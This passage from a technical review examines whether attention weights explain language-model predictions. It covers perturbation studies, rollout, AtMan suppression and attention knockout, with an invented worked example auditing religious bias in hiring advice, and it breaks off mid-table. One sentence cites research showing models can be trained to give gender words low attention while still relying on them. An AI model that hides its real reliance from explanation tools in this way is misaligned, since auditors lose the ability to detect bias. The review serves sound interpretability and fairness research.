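Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. The ranges in the table cover the classes within a task. The last column is for a simpler network that processes each word separately.

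| Task | Recurrent network, gradient | Recurrent network, leave-one-out | Network without context, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in medical records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Inference | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

A τ of 0.37 means that attention and gradients put about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. A τ of 0.65 means about 82%. Long texts contain many irrelevant words whose order is arbitrary, which can lower τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but point out that the same noise should affect the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores. That agreement was higher by more than 0.2 on average, except for inference.

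For the second idea, they kept the word vectors fixed and shuffled the weights among the words 100 times. One negative film review had a large weight on "waste", but shuffling its weights typically changed the predicted probability by only 0.006. They also used an optimiser to search for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In the film review, the optimiser moved the attention from "waste" to "was" and the prediction stayed the same. It found similarly large changes in the weights for many texts in every dataset.

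A small calculation shows why this is so easy. In a yes-or-no classifier of this kind, each word's vector amounts to a single number in favour of "yes" or against it, and the prediction depends only on the weighted average of those numbers. Suppose a classifier has to decide whether "She treats children" describes a nurse, and the three words have the values 3, 1 and −1. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give

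0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 1.6

Weights of 0.3, 0.7 and 0 also give 1.6. One map would highlight "she" and the other "treats", but the prediction would be the same. Film reviews in the dataset average 179 words, which allows many more such rearrangements.

In medical records of patients with diabetes, moving the attention did change the prediction, probably because a few words determine the diagnosis and nothing else in the record can replace them. The same might be true of a lone "Muslim" in a short prompt, if the output depends on it at all.

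### Removing the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set weights to zero instead of moving them, and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. Their networks sorted questions by topic and predicted the ratings of reviews. In the main version, the last attention layer weighed whole sentences. Setting the largest sentence weight to zero nearly always changed the output probabilities more than doing the same to a random one. But in 84% to 90% of the texts, neither change altered the predicted class. A long review may contain several sentences that each reveal the rating, just as a prompt may contain both "she" and "her".

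They then removed items one by one, starting with the largest weight, until the predicted class changed. If the weights ranked the items well, this should have taken only a few removals. Ranking by gradient often took fewer removals than ranking by attention. In every network that used context, this happened in at least 1.6 times as many texts as those in which attention took fewer. Some networks gave weights to hundreds of separate words, and often a large share of these had to be removed before the class changed, so the few words that an attention map highlights were not enough to account for the decision.

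The review by Kadem and Zheng says that removing low-attention tokens sometimes caused catastrophic failures in Serrano and Smith's experiments, but the paper reports milder results. When a random item had more effect than the one with the largest weight, the two weights were usually close together. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a guide to importance, though a noisy one.

### The reply

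Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the experiments with rearranged weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and searched for new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any actual network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also held that attention offers an explanation, not necessarily the only one, so finding a second explanation does not make the first one false.

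"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests and ran them on recurrent networks with yes-or-no tasks. The first test gave every word the same weight and retrained the networks. This lowered F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, by less than 0.01 on two sets of news texts, but it cut F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes records. The paper argues that where equal weights work just as well, shuffling the weights is bound to have little effect and proves nothing about attention in general.

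In their second test, they trained the same network eight times from different random starting points to measure how much the weights vary by chance. The weights hardly changed on short film-review sentences but changed a good deal on records of patients without diabetes. That variation makes the drastic rearrangements that Jain and Wallace found for those records less impressive.

For the third test, they took the weights from a trained recurrent network and forced them on a simple network that sees each word without its neighbours. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help. The fourth test trained a rival network to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words. For each text, it minimised

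difference between the predictions − λ × difference between the attention weights

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on different weights. Unlike the weights that Jain and Wallace found, these come from a single network that has to work for all texts. The researchers then gave the rival's weights to the simple network too. The table shows the F1 scores of the simple network.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
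|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Trained recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Rival network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the recurrent network's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, and mostly did much worse with the rival's weights. Still, on full film reviews, one rival had clearly different attention, matched the original's F1 and changed the predicted probabilities by only 0.014 on average. Wiegreffe and Pinter say this should make people cautious about treating attention as the one true explanation of a prediction.

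Despite their opposing titles, the two sides agree that trained weights tend to pick out words that are useful for the task across a dataset. Someone auditing a single prompt needs to know whether "she" changed that output, which the third test doesn't measure. Allowing several valid explanations also makes it harder to clear a model of bias. If one map highlights "she", another highlights "treats" and both count as explanations, then a map without "she" is no evidence that the model ignored it.

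### From recurrent networks to transformers

The figures from 2019 apply to networks with a single attention layer, mostly on classification tasks. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, also found that equal weights barely hurt text classification, but warned that conclusions from classification may not hold for inference or translation. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train rival networks for question answering and inference as well, but the method failed to produce different weights for those tasks. Unlike these classifiers, a transformer can move information between positions only through attention, so shuffling all its attention weights should be expected to affect its output.

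The problem of mixed vectors does carry over. Serrano and Smith compared networks that represented each word using the whole text, only its close neighbours, or no context. The more context a network used, the more items they had to remove to change its decision. Without context, attention ranked words about as well as gradients did, or better. Jain and Wallace saw the same pattern in their correlations. In a recurrent network, the vector for "treats" may already contain the information that the person is a woman, so a weight on "treats" can be partly a weight on "she". Transformers mix information from different positions again in every layer, which should make the problem worse in higher layers.

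Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tested whether attention weights reflect the importance of words in a small six-layer transformer. The model predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural from the beginning of a sentence, such as "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown word" token and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. They then compared these changes with the attention weights at the position from which the model made its prediction. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last, and it varied widely between sentences. In this model, using a middle-layer weight to judge a word's importance is therefore close to guessing.

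### Large weights on short vectors

Even within one layer, a token with a large weight can contribute little if its value vector is short. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) therefore measure a token's contribution by the length of α · f(x), where α is its attention weight and f(x) is its value vector multiplied by the head's output matrix.

Suppose a head gives "she" a weight of 0.8 and "operates" a weight of 0.2, and the transformed vectors have two entries each.

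| Token | Weight | Transformed vector | Its length | Contribution | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 0.8 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.24, 0.32) | 0.4 |
| operates | 0.2 | (2.4, −3.2) | 4 | (0.48, −0.64) | 0.8 |

"She" gets four times as much attention, but "operates" adds twice as much to the output.

In BERT's 144 heads, vector lengths typically differed from the average by about 22%. In the most variable head, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. For ordinary words, a token's weight had almost no correlation with the length of its vector (−0.06), so ignoring length adds noise to the weights without pushing them consistently in one direction.

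Frequent words had shorter vectors than rare ones, with a correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and the length of its vector. The attention weights did not depend on frequency in this way. Because "she" and "he" are far more frequent than "Muslim" or "Hispanic", comparing raw weights would probably exaggerate the role of the pronouns relative to religious or ethnic terms. Multiplying each weight by the length of the word's vector would correct for this.

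### Attention parked on uninformative tokens

The weights in a row must sum to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant to the head. In BERT, much of the attention goes to full stops, commas and the separator token that marks the end of a passage. Earlier researchers had noticed that changing the weights on the separator hardly affected BERT's predictions, and suspected that heads put unneeded attention there. Kobayashi and colleagues supported this by finding that the larger a head's weight on the separator, the shorter the separator's vector tended to be (a correlation of −0.69), so even a large weight added little to the head's output.

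This can make a social attribute term look less important than it is. Suppose the separator gets 90% of the attention and contributes almost nothing, while "she" gets 5%. "She" then has half of the attention that matters. Leaving the separator out of the chart and rescaling the other weights can cause the opposite mistake, because a mostly idle head will appear to concentrate on "she". Measuring the length of each contribution avoids both problems. Kobayashi and colleagues studied only BERT and a translation model, so the amount of attention given to tokens that contribute almost nothing may be quite different in a current chatbot.

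A small weight can mislead for reasons other than parked attention. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2020) found that models can give gender words little attention and still rely on them.

### Support or opposition

Attention weights and contribution lengths are never negative, so neither can show whether a word made the output more or less likely. In the example above, the second entry is positive in the vector for "she" and negative in the vector for "operates". If later layers used this entry to decide between "nurse" and "surgeon", one word would favor "nurse" and the other "surgeon", even though both contributions have positive lengths.

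In a study of bias, the main question is often whether a word pushed the model towards its answer or away from it. In the biographies collected by De-Arteaga and colleagues, their simplest classifier, which only recorded which words occur, recognised 71% of the male surgeons but 54.5% of the female ones. Suppose a network with attention has the same tendency and correctly labels a woman as a surgeon, with a large weight on "she". A reader of the attention map might think that "she" helped, when it actually made the right answer less likely.

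Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens. They took the token with the largest weight, removed it and computed

ΔC = probability of the predicted class with the token − probability without it

A negative value means the token had been weakening the prediction. The results are averages over three ways of removing a token: deleting it, masking it and blocking attention to it. The table shows how often the sign was wrong. In the second column, each weight is multiplied by its gradient, which can be negative, and in the third, only the sign of the gradient is used.

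| Task | Attention weight | Weight × gradient | Weight × sign of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of Yelp reviews | 31% | 2% | 16% |
| Topics of news articles | 28% | 3% | 18% |
| Questions about pictures | 40% | 6% | 27% |

In about a third of cases, the most attended token was evidence against the answer. Multiplying the weights by their gradients takes little compute and removes most of these errors. This method's error rate was 14 percentage points higher in transformers than in the other networks. In tests on two review datasets, errors also became more frequent as the researchers added layers. Liu and colleagues used recurrent and convolutional networks for the text tasks, and transformers only for questions about pictures, so the exact rates for a language model remain uncertain, but the underlying problem applies to any model whose weights come from a softmax.

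### Combining the layers

All these corrections apply to a single layer. To trace attention back to the original words, Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout and attention flow. Both start by averaging the weights over all the heads in a layer. They then allow for the residual stream, which carries each position's own vector past the attention part, by mixing the attention matrix W with the identity matrix I:

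A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

Half of the weight now stays at the position itself. Rollout multiplies these matrices together, from the last layer down to the first:

rollout = A_L × A_(L−1) × … × A_1

Each entry in the product adds up the values of all the routes from a word to a position. A route's value comes from multiplying the weights of its steps.

When a two-layer model reads "The nurse said that", suppose the position of "that" in the second layer gives 80% of its attention to "said" and 20% to itself. In the first layer, "said" gives 60% to "nurse" and 40% to itself, while "that" attends only to itself. Rollout averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, which halves the weight from "that" to "said" to 0.4 and the weight from "said" to "nurse" to 0.3. It then multiplies the two, giving "nurse" a score of 0.12 even though "that" gives it no attention in the second layer.

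Attention flow treats the same network as a system of pipes, with each weight as the capacity of a pipe, and computes the most that could flow from one end to the other. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the flow to "nurse" is 0.3. Routes that share a pipe also share its capacity. Flow takes much longer to compute than rollout. Doubling the length of a text multiplies the work by about 16 for flow and 4 for rollout. Deiseroth and colleagues consider flow too computationally demanding for large language models.

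In the transformer that predicted singular and plural verbs, rollout and flow at the last layer had a correlation of about 0.7 with the effect of replacing a word, compared with 0.29 for raw weights. In a smaller version of BERT that classified the sentiment of film reviews, all three measures correlated only weakly with gradients, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.14.

Abnar and Zuidema also hid the pronoun in "The author talked to Sara about her book" and compared the probabilities BERT gave to "his" and "her" with the attention from the hidden position to "author" and "Sara". Rollout and flow were both consistent with the pronoun BERT gave the higher probability, but the raw weights in the last layer were not. In a similar sentence about Mary and John, only flow was consistent. These examples illustrate the method, but two sentences are too few to show that it works for pronouns in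 general.

In models that generate text from left to right, the causal mask makes attention accumulate at the beginning of the text. Suppose every position in "The nurse said that" divides its attention equally among the words it can see. After two layers, rollout from the last position gives "The" 26%, "nurse" 19% and "said" 16%, purely because of their order. After 12 layers, "The" has about 92%. A social attribute term near the start of a prompt would look important in such a model whatever it meant. Abnar and Zuidema therefore recommend correcting for the number of words each position can see before using either method on these models.

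Deiseroth and colleagues compared rollout with their own method of suppressing attention on generative models. They adapted rollout by adding the answer to the prompt and collecting the attention from the answer's positions. On SQuAD, a set of reading questions, rollout scored 23.1 for mean average precision, which measures how well a method ranks the relevant text above the rest, and suppression scored 73.7. They did not mention correcting rollout for the number of visible words, which may explain part of the gap. Rollout also ignores the output probabilities, so for the prompt "The nurse said that", it produces the same map from the last position whether we ask why "she" was likely or why "he" was not.

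Like raw weights, rollout has no negative values, and it leaves out the value vectors and the feedforward layers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which studies the method's mathematical properties, therefore treats rollout's results as an approximation of how a transformer's vectors develop.

### Where attention maps are useful

The best evidence in favour of attention comes from translation, where a translated word can often be matched to a word in the original. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer to translate German into English and used its attention to match the words of each sentence pair. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% when matching by raw weights and 25.0% when matching by the length of the contributions. Two programs designed for this job had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%, so attention in that layer can be used to match words nearly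 as well as specialised software does. The average over all layers was much worse, at 68.5% for weights and 60.4% for lengths, so the result depends heavily on picking the right layer.

Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether such maps can help another model. They applied several explanation methods to translation models trained by others, mapping which source words mattered for each translated word, and fed the maps into the attention of a smaller, untrained student model. The student translated German, French and Arabic into English. Maps made from attention were among the three kinds that improved its translations most consistently. Most of the gradient methods helped less, although gradients had usually been the better guide in the 2019 experiments.

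However, the researchers made the maps from the finished translation, so each map gave the student some information about the text it was supposed to produce. They did this deliberately and used the scores only to compare explanation methods. Attention maps were also the easiest for a separate transformer to learn to reproduce, and the methods whose maps it reproduced best tended to help the student most. Attention maps may therefore have helped partly because they suit another transformer's attention, rather than because they are more faithful to the first model.

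Matching translated words to their sources is also easier than finding bias. A translated "she" usually has an identifiable source, and an attention map is correct if it points there. When a model gives different career advice to a Muslim applicant, no single word of the answer corresponds to "Muslim", and the effect may be spread over many heads and positions. Researchers can check attention maps for such cases against measured unfairness, or use them to choose which weights to change and which heads to remove. For example, if "Muslim" makes a large contribution in one layer, researchers have good reason to suppress attention to it there and see whether the advice changes.

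## Turning down attention to the term

A large attention weight on "Muslim" is a reason to suspect that the word affects the answer. To test this, a researcher can keep the prompt unchanged, make the other tokens attend less to the word, and run the model again. In 2023 Deiseroth and colleagues introduced AtMan, short for attention manipulation, which does this for models that generate text. Several of them worked at Aleph Alpha, a German AI company that offers AtMan to its customers.

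### AtMan step by step

The first step is an ordinary run. The model reads the prompt and a target, which can be its own answer or any other continuation, and the researcher records the target's cross-entropy. In the second run, AtMan picks one token of the prompt and multiplies every attention score that this token receives by 1 − f:

new score = (1 − f) × old score

It does so in every head and every layer. Deiseroth and colleagues set f to 0.9, so each score shrinks to a tenth. Everything from the softmax onwards runs as usual. The importance of the token is the change in cross-entropy:

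importance = cross-entropy with the token suppressed − cross-entropy in the ordinary run

A positive result means that the token made the target more likely, and a negative one that it made the target less likely.

A head's scores form a grid with a row for each token that attends and a column for each token that receives attention. The paper's text describes a change to the term's column, but the subscripts in its equation seem to select the term's row. If so, code written from the equation would change what the term attends to, not how much attention it gets.

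In the example about fries, "burgers" got the highest score, 14.2. Even if 14.2 is the new cross-entropy and not the increase in it, the probability of "fries" fell from 18% to less than one in a million. That drop is surprisingly large for a prompt that still contains "likes to eat", so suppression may do more than hide a word.

A negative f amplifies a token. Aleph Alpha's product page *Attention manipulation (AtMan)* gives examples of both amplification and suppression. The model continues the prompt "I like soccer and basketball. Today I will play" with "soccer", but when "soccer" is suppressed, it continues with "basketball with my friends".

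Scoring every token of a prompt takes one extra run per token, but probing one social attribute term takes only one extra run in total. AtMan also uses hardly more memory than an ordinary run, while the gradient-based method that Deiseroth and colleagues compared it with needed more than twice as much.

### Suppressing similar tokens together

If a prompt contains both "she" and "her", suppressing one leaves the other in place. AtMan therefore has a second version that suppresses similar tokens at the same time. It measures the cosine similarity s between the vectors with which two tokens enter the first layer (1 means that they point in the same direction) and multiplies the scores of the second token by

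1 − f × s if s is at least 0.7, and 1 otherwise.

With f = 0.9, a token with a similarity of 0.8 keeps 28% of its score, and one with a similarity of 0.69 keeps all of it. AtMan computes the similarities once and uses them in every layer.

Deiseroth and colleagues designed this version mainly for pictures, where one object covers many tokens, and they chose 0.9 and 0.7 by trying values on a sample of pictures. The 0.7 threshold may not suit words. Terms for different religions occur in similar contexts, so "Muslim" and "Christian" may well have similar vectors. In a prompt that mentions both, suppressing one could then suppress the other and hide the difference the researcher wants to measure. The first-layer vectors also ignore context, so the method would treat both uses of "black" alike in "a black woman ordered a black coffee". It is safer to list the related terms by hand, or at least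 to print every token that passes the threshold before running anything.

### When suppression raises the weight

Multiplying a word's score by 0.1 is meant to reduce attention to that word, but it increases attention when the score is negative. In the earlier row from "The nurse said that", the scores are 2 for "nurse", 1 for "said", 0 for "that" and −1 for "The". Multiplying the score of "nurse" by 0.1 gives 0.2, and its weight falls from 0.64 to 0.23. Multiplying the score of "The" by 0.1 gives −0.1, which is higher than −1, so its weight rises from 0.03 to about 0.08.

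Adding 3 to all four scores does not change the original weights, but it changes the effect of multiplying a score by 0.1. The score of "The" becomes 2, multiplying it by 0.1 gives 0.2, and its weight falls to 0.005. If 3 is subtracted from all the scores instead, the score of "nurse" becomes −1, and the multiplication meant to suppress it raises its weight from 0.64 to 0.82.

The size of this offset in a real model is arbitrary. Adding the same vector to every key in a head shifts all the scores in a row by the same amount, the dot product of that vector with the query, divided by √d. The softmax cancels the shift, so the model's predictions stay exactly the same, and training on them doesn't favor one offset over another. AtMan's multiplication could therefore have opposite effects on two networks that make identical predictions for every text.

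A larger f doesn't help either. With f = 1, the score of "nurse" becomes 0, but the word still gets 20% of the attention. Deiseroth and colleagues point out in an appendix that removing a token requires a score of minus infinity, not zero. They suggest adding the logarithm of a factor to the score instead of multiplying. In their tests on pictures, adding was slightly better than multiplying for single tokens and slightly worse when they suppressed similar tokens together, so they kept multiplication for the main method.

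The company's interface does the opposite by default. It adds the logarithm of 0.1, about −2.3, to the scores, according to *Explanation*, Aleph Alpha's documentation page for this function. Multiplication remains an option, but the interface first subtracts each row's lowest score from every score in the row. (The printed formula has a doubled minus sign, which would add the lowest score, but the company surely means to subtract it, since only that makes every score zero or higher.) After this shift, multiplication can no longer raise a weight. It also can't lower the weight of the token with the lowest score, because that score is now zero and a tenth of zero is zero.

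The table shows the result of each treatment, applied to one word at a time.

| Treatment | Weight of "nurse" | Weight of "The" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Multiply its score by 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Add 3 to every score, then multiply its score by 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Subtract the lowest score from every score, then multiply its score by 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Add the logarithm of 0.1 to its score | 0.15 | 0.003 |
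| Set its score to minus infinity | 0 | 0 |

So "AtMan" can mean several different interventions. In *AtManRL*, which shares two authors with the original paper, Höth, Kersting and colleagues (2026) describe AtMan as adding a fixed negative number to the scores and don't mention multiplication. In the introduction to their released code, Deiseroth and colleagues say that it manipulates attention in all layers and measures the change in the target's log-probability, but they don't say which formula it uses. It is worth checking the formula in the attention function before running the code, and checking which version produced any reported result.

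By default, the interface picks a unit of text that gives about 30 scores, so in a long document it may score whole sentences and never "Muslim" on its own. If the user marks only part of a token, the interface suppresses attention to that token proportionally less. For example, if a model stores "Muslims" as one token and the user marks only "Muslim", the suppression factor would be about 0.23 instead of 0.1. The user can also ask for absolute or squared scores, but these would hide whether the term helped or hurt.

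### Adding a constant, blocking attention and zeroing values

Adding a constant has a simple effect on the weights. If c is the factor whose logarithm goes into the score and w the original weight, then

new weight = c × w / (1 − w + c × w)

The offset cancels out. With c = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 falls to 0.09, but a weight of 0.99 falls only to 0.91. The suppression therefore has little effect on a head that attends almost exclusively to the term, and that head may matter most. Testing several values of c, including very small ones, shows whether this is happening.

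As c approaches zero, the added constant approaches minus infinity and suppression becomes attention knockout. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) traces the technique to a 2023 paper by Geva and colleagues and applies it by adding minus infinity to the chosen scores in every head. The softmax then divides all the attention among the remaining tokens. In the example, attention to "said" rises from 0.24 to 0.67, to "that" from 0.09 to 0.24, and to "The" from 0.03 to 0.09.

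Setting the weight of "nurse" to zero after the softmax and rescaling the others to sum to 1 gives the same attention weights as a knockout. If "nurse" originally had weight w, each remaining weight w′ becomes w′ / (1 − w) either way. Serrano and Smith's removal of the largest weights was therefore also a knockout, though only in a single attention layer.

Without the rescaling, the remaining weights keep their old values and sum to only 0.36. This is equivalent to replacing the value vector of "nurse" with zeros, which is called value zeroing. With the same values as before (0.1 for "nurse", 1 for "said" and "that", and 10 for "The"), the head's output is 0.71 before any intervention. Value zeroing lowers it to 0.64, while knockout raises it to 1.81. Nearly all of the change under knockout comes from the extra attention to the other words, especially "The", rather than from the loss of "nurse".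 A large effect from knockout therefore does not prove that the term's own content was important.

A weakness of value zeroing is that the term's key still determines how much attention the term takes from other words. If "Muslim" attracts more attention than "Christian", the other words contribute less in the "Muslim" prompt, even though neither term contributes anything itself. Some information about religion therefore still affects the output. Knockout removes the influence of both the key and the value, so running both methods can help separate the two influences. If an effect survives value zeroing but disappears under knockout, the term probably works by drawing attention away from other words.

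### Blocking everything is the same as deleting the term

Suppose a researcher blocks attention to "Muslim" from every other token, in every head and every layer. At the start of the first layer, the vectors at the other positions contain no information about the word. Only attention moves information between positions, so with attention to the word blocked, they still contain none when the second layer begins. The same is true of every later layer. The model makes its prediction from the last position, which has therefore received no information about the word, either directly or through other tokens.

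The output is therefore the same as if the researcher had deleted the term and kept every other token's position number unchanged. In "volunteers for a Muslim charity", the model in effect processes "volunteers for a" and "charity" with a gap between them. What the term's own position attends to does not affect the output, because no other position attends to the term. If the term has several tokens, all of them are blocked together and the gap is wider.

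Full knockout's only advantage over deleting the term from the text is that the words after it keep their positions. Otherwise it provides the same information as deletion, but takes more work and requires access to the model's internals. It can't show how the term influenced the answer. Suppression adds information only when it is partial or limited to certain layers or attending tokens.

Full knockout is still worth running once to test the code. With "Muslim" and "Christian" each stored as one token, the two prompts must give the same output under full knockout, apart from rounding errors. Any larger difference means that information about the term is getting past the block. A common cause would be the keys and values that a model stores while it reads the prompt, to avoid recomputing them for every word of the answer. If the block begins only with the answer, the stored vectors of words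 after the term, such as "charity", already contain information about it.

### Choosing layers and attending tokens

Knockouts limited to some of the layers can show where a model picks up a piece of information. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-VL, a 28-layer model that answers questions about pictures. They selected 2,323 questions that the model answered correctly with the relevant picture alone but got wrong when they added five irrelevant pictures. Then they blocked attention to the irrelevant pictures and counted how many of these questions the model answered correctly.

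| Tokens that could not attend to the irrelevant pictures | Layers | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 9–17 | 56% |
| All text tokens | 9–17 | 47% |
| Only the position that produces the answer | 9–17 | 3% |
| All text tokens | All 28 | 57% |

The answer position attended little to the irrelevant pictures. Mostly, the words of the question took in information from the pictures, and the answer position then got it from those words. Blocking the text tokens' attention to these pictures in the first nine layers repaired between 8% and 33% of the failures, depending on the set of questions, while blocking it in the last ten layers repaired only 5% to 13%. A researcher who tested only the answer position or only the upper layers would have concluded that the irrelevant pictures made almost no difference. The block in the first row, which Huynh and colleagues call a "full-deletion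 control", doesn't fully delete the pictures when applied over nine layers, because information can leave them in earlier layers.

Likewise, a social attribute term such as "Muslim" may still influence the answer through "charity" or through the words of the question, even if blocking the last position has no effect. Osaka and colleagues found this pattern when a larger version of the same model had to count objects in a picture and reply with only the number. Blocking the answer's access to the picture had no observable effect. Blocking the question's words from accessing the picture lowered accuracy, unless the block was confined to roughly the last third of the network. Even an effect of zero doesn't rule out that the model uses the information. Other routes may compensate, and, as Osaka and colleagues point out, individual answers can change in opposite directions without affecting the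 average.

Guessing the right layers in advance is hard. In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) studied a model that chooses between options, each with a short name and a description. When they moved the names to the wrong descriptions, one trained version followed the name rather than the description in 66.9% of 320 questions. They had predicted that the model would read the names in the first third of its 28 layers, but it read them in the middle. Blocking attention from each option to its own name in layers 14 to 17 reduced this rate to 16.2%, while accuracy with the original names stayed at about 90%. Blocking attention from the options to the question, to the other options or to the text had no effect.

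Trying many layers and keeping the best result can exaggerate an effect. Khan and colleagues therefore chose the layers using two kinds of questions and tested them on two others, where the block was just as successful (from 75.0% to 19.4%). Attention weights can help narrow the search, because the block tended to have the largest effect in the layers where attention from the options to their names was strongest (a correlation of 0.73).

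One of their results is a warning for anyone testing a model trained to avoid bias. They had trained another version with scrambled names so that it would rely on the descriptions. On the same questions, its answers followed the name only about 11% of the time. When they blocked attention to the descriptions, this rose to 56–58% in the models trained this way. These models still processed the names, but the descriptions normally had more influence on their answers. A model trained to treat religions equally might likewise still use the religious term, with a visible effect on its answers only when the other evidence in the prompt is weak.

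### Does suppression avoid unfamiliar inputs?

Deiseroth and colleagues argue that AtMan avoids the main drawback of masking or deleting words because it leaves the value vectors alone, so the model never receives a strange input. Höth and colleagues make the same claim for the additive version and add that the words keep their positions. Both points are correct for the first layer, whose input is an ordinary prompt. But later layers receive vectors computed from attention weights that the model would not have produced itself, so their values change even though AtMan never edits them directly. As the small example showed, blocking one word can more than double a head's output.

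According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), an explanation is faithful only if it predicts the effects of interventions and the model's training included interventions of that kind. The paper says perturbation methods fail the second condition. AtMan would fail it too, unless the model had been trained with suppressed attention. Training with a causal mask does not count, because the mask never hides a word in the middle of the visible text.

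Blocking attention was one of the two mildest ways to remove words for BERT, but it made most texts unusual for the general instruction-following version of Gemma that Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested. They altered at least a tenth of each text, so suppressing one term should do less harm, but it could still make a text unusual for the model.

Replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" meets the strict standard much better, since both phrases are common in ordinary text. It therefore makes sense to use a swap to establish that the term matters, and suppression to find out how. A researcher can also combine the two methods by applying the same suppression to both prompts of a minimal pair and measuring the difference between the results. Any general disturbance that affects both prompts equally then cancels out.

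### How well AtMan did in tests

Deiseroth and colleagues tested AtMan on text using GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and reading questions from SQuAD. The dataset has 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, and for each question people marked the few words that contain the answer. Each explanation method scored every token in the paragraph by its importance to the answer, and the researchers compared these scores with the marked words.

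AtMan reached a mean average precision of 73.7, which here means that an average of 73.7% of the total importance score for each question fell on the words people had marked. Elsewhere, the term usually refers to a measure of ranking. The next-best method, which combines attention with gradients, scored 72.7 and had slightly higher recall than AtMan. Two simpler gradient methods scored 51.7 and 49.5.

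A one-point lead is small, and newer methods have since appeared. One of them, *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), traces a prediction backwards through the network.

Deiseroth and colleagues also report that masking tokens entirely worked less well than suppressing them more gently. This may not be a reason to prefer AtMan to knockout, because the comparison used pictures, where neighbouring tokens show parts of the same object and masking one of them achieves little. The comparison probably didn't test knockout, since the caption of the relevant chart describes masking as multiplication by 1 − f, which can bring a score to zero but not to minus infinity.

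Agreement with the marked words doesn't prove that the scores are faithful, because the marks show where a person would find the answer. GPT-J might have learned some answers from its training data, which included Wikipedia. A faithful method should then give the marked words low scores, which the test would wrongly count as errors. Deiseroth and colleagues chose tasks that only require the model to recall information from the prompt, to separate the quality of the explanations from the model's own interpretation. That makes the test fairer, but also easier than looking for bias. In SQuAD the answer usually appears word for word in the paragraph, so suppressing it prevents the model from copying it, whereas a model that gives a Muslim applicant worse advice isn't copying that advice from the prompt.

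AtMan defines a token's score as the effect of suppressing that token, so in that sense the score can't be wrong. But it is uncertain what the effect means. Höth and colleagues regard a measurable influence on the answer as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

### A complete procedure for one religious term

Suppose a researcher wants to know how the word "Muslim" affects a model's advice on job applicants. All the numbers here are invented. The prompt describes an accountant with six years of experience who "volunteers for a Muslim charity" and asks whether the firm should interview the applicant, yes or no. The model has 32 layers and stores "Muslim" and "Christian" as one token each.

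Before the first run, the researcher writes down the outcome measure (here the log ratio of "yes" to "no"), the factor, the groups of layers and the attending tokens to be tested. The researcher then swaps the term in the text to check for a gap in the outcome, because without one suppression would have little to explain. The log ratio is 0.60 with "Muslim", 1.40 with "Christian" and 1.30 without either word, which corresponds to a "yes" in 65%, 80% and 79% of cases. The gap between the two religions is 0.80.

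To test the code, the researcher first adds zero to the scores, which must leave the output unchanged. Khan and colleagues ran a similar check on their own attention code, whose outputs differed from the original model's by no more than 0.00006. Next, the researcher checks full knockout, which must give both prompts the same log ratio, and here it gives 1.22 for each. Deleting the word gives 1.30 instead, because knockout leaves an empty place in the text and deletion does not.

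The researcher then partially suppresses the term by adding the logarithm of c to the attention scores it receives in all heads and layers, without suppressing similar tokens. The gap falls from 0.80 to 0.62 with c = 0.5, to 0.35 with c = 0.1 and to 0.06 with c = 0.01. This steady decline is reassuring, because a jump to 2 at c = 0.1, for example, would probably have meant that the suppression had disturbed the model in some other way. At c = 0.1, the log ratio is 0.95 for the Muslim applicant and 1.30 for the Christian one, so most of the change comes from the Muslim applicant's prompt. In this example, "Muslim" lowers the chance of an interview more than "Christian" raises it.

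To find the route, the researcher blocks attention to the term in one group of layers at a time, first from all later tokens and then only from the last position of the prompt, where the model begins its answer. The table shows the gap that remains.

| Layers | All later tokens blocked | Only the last position blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
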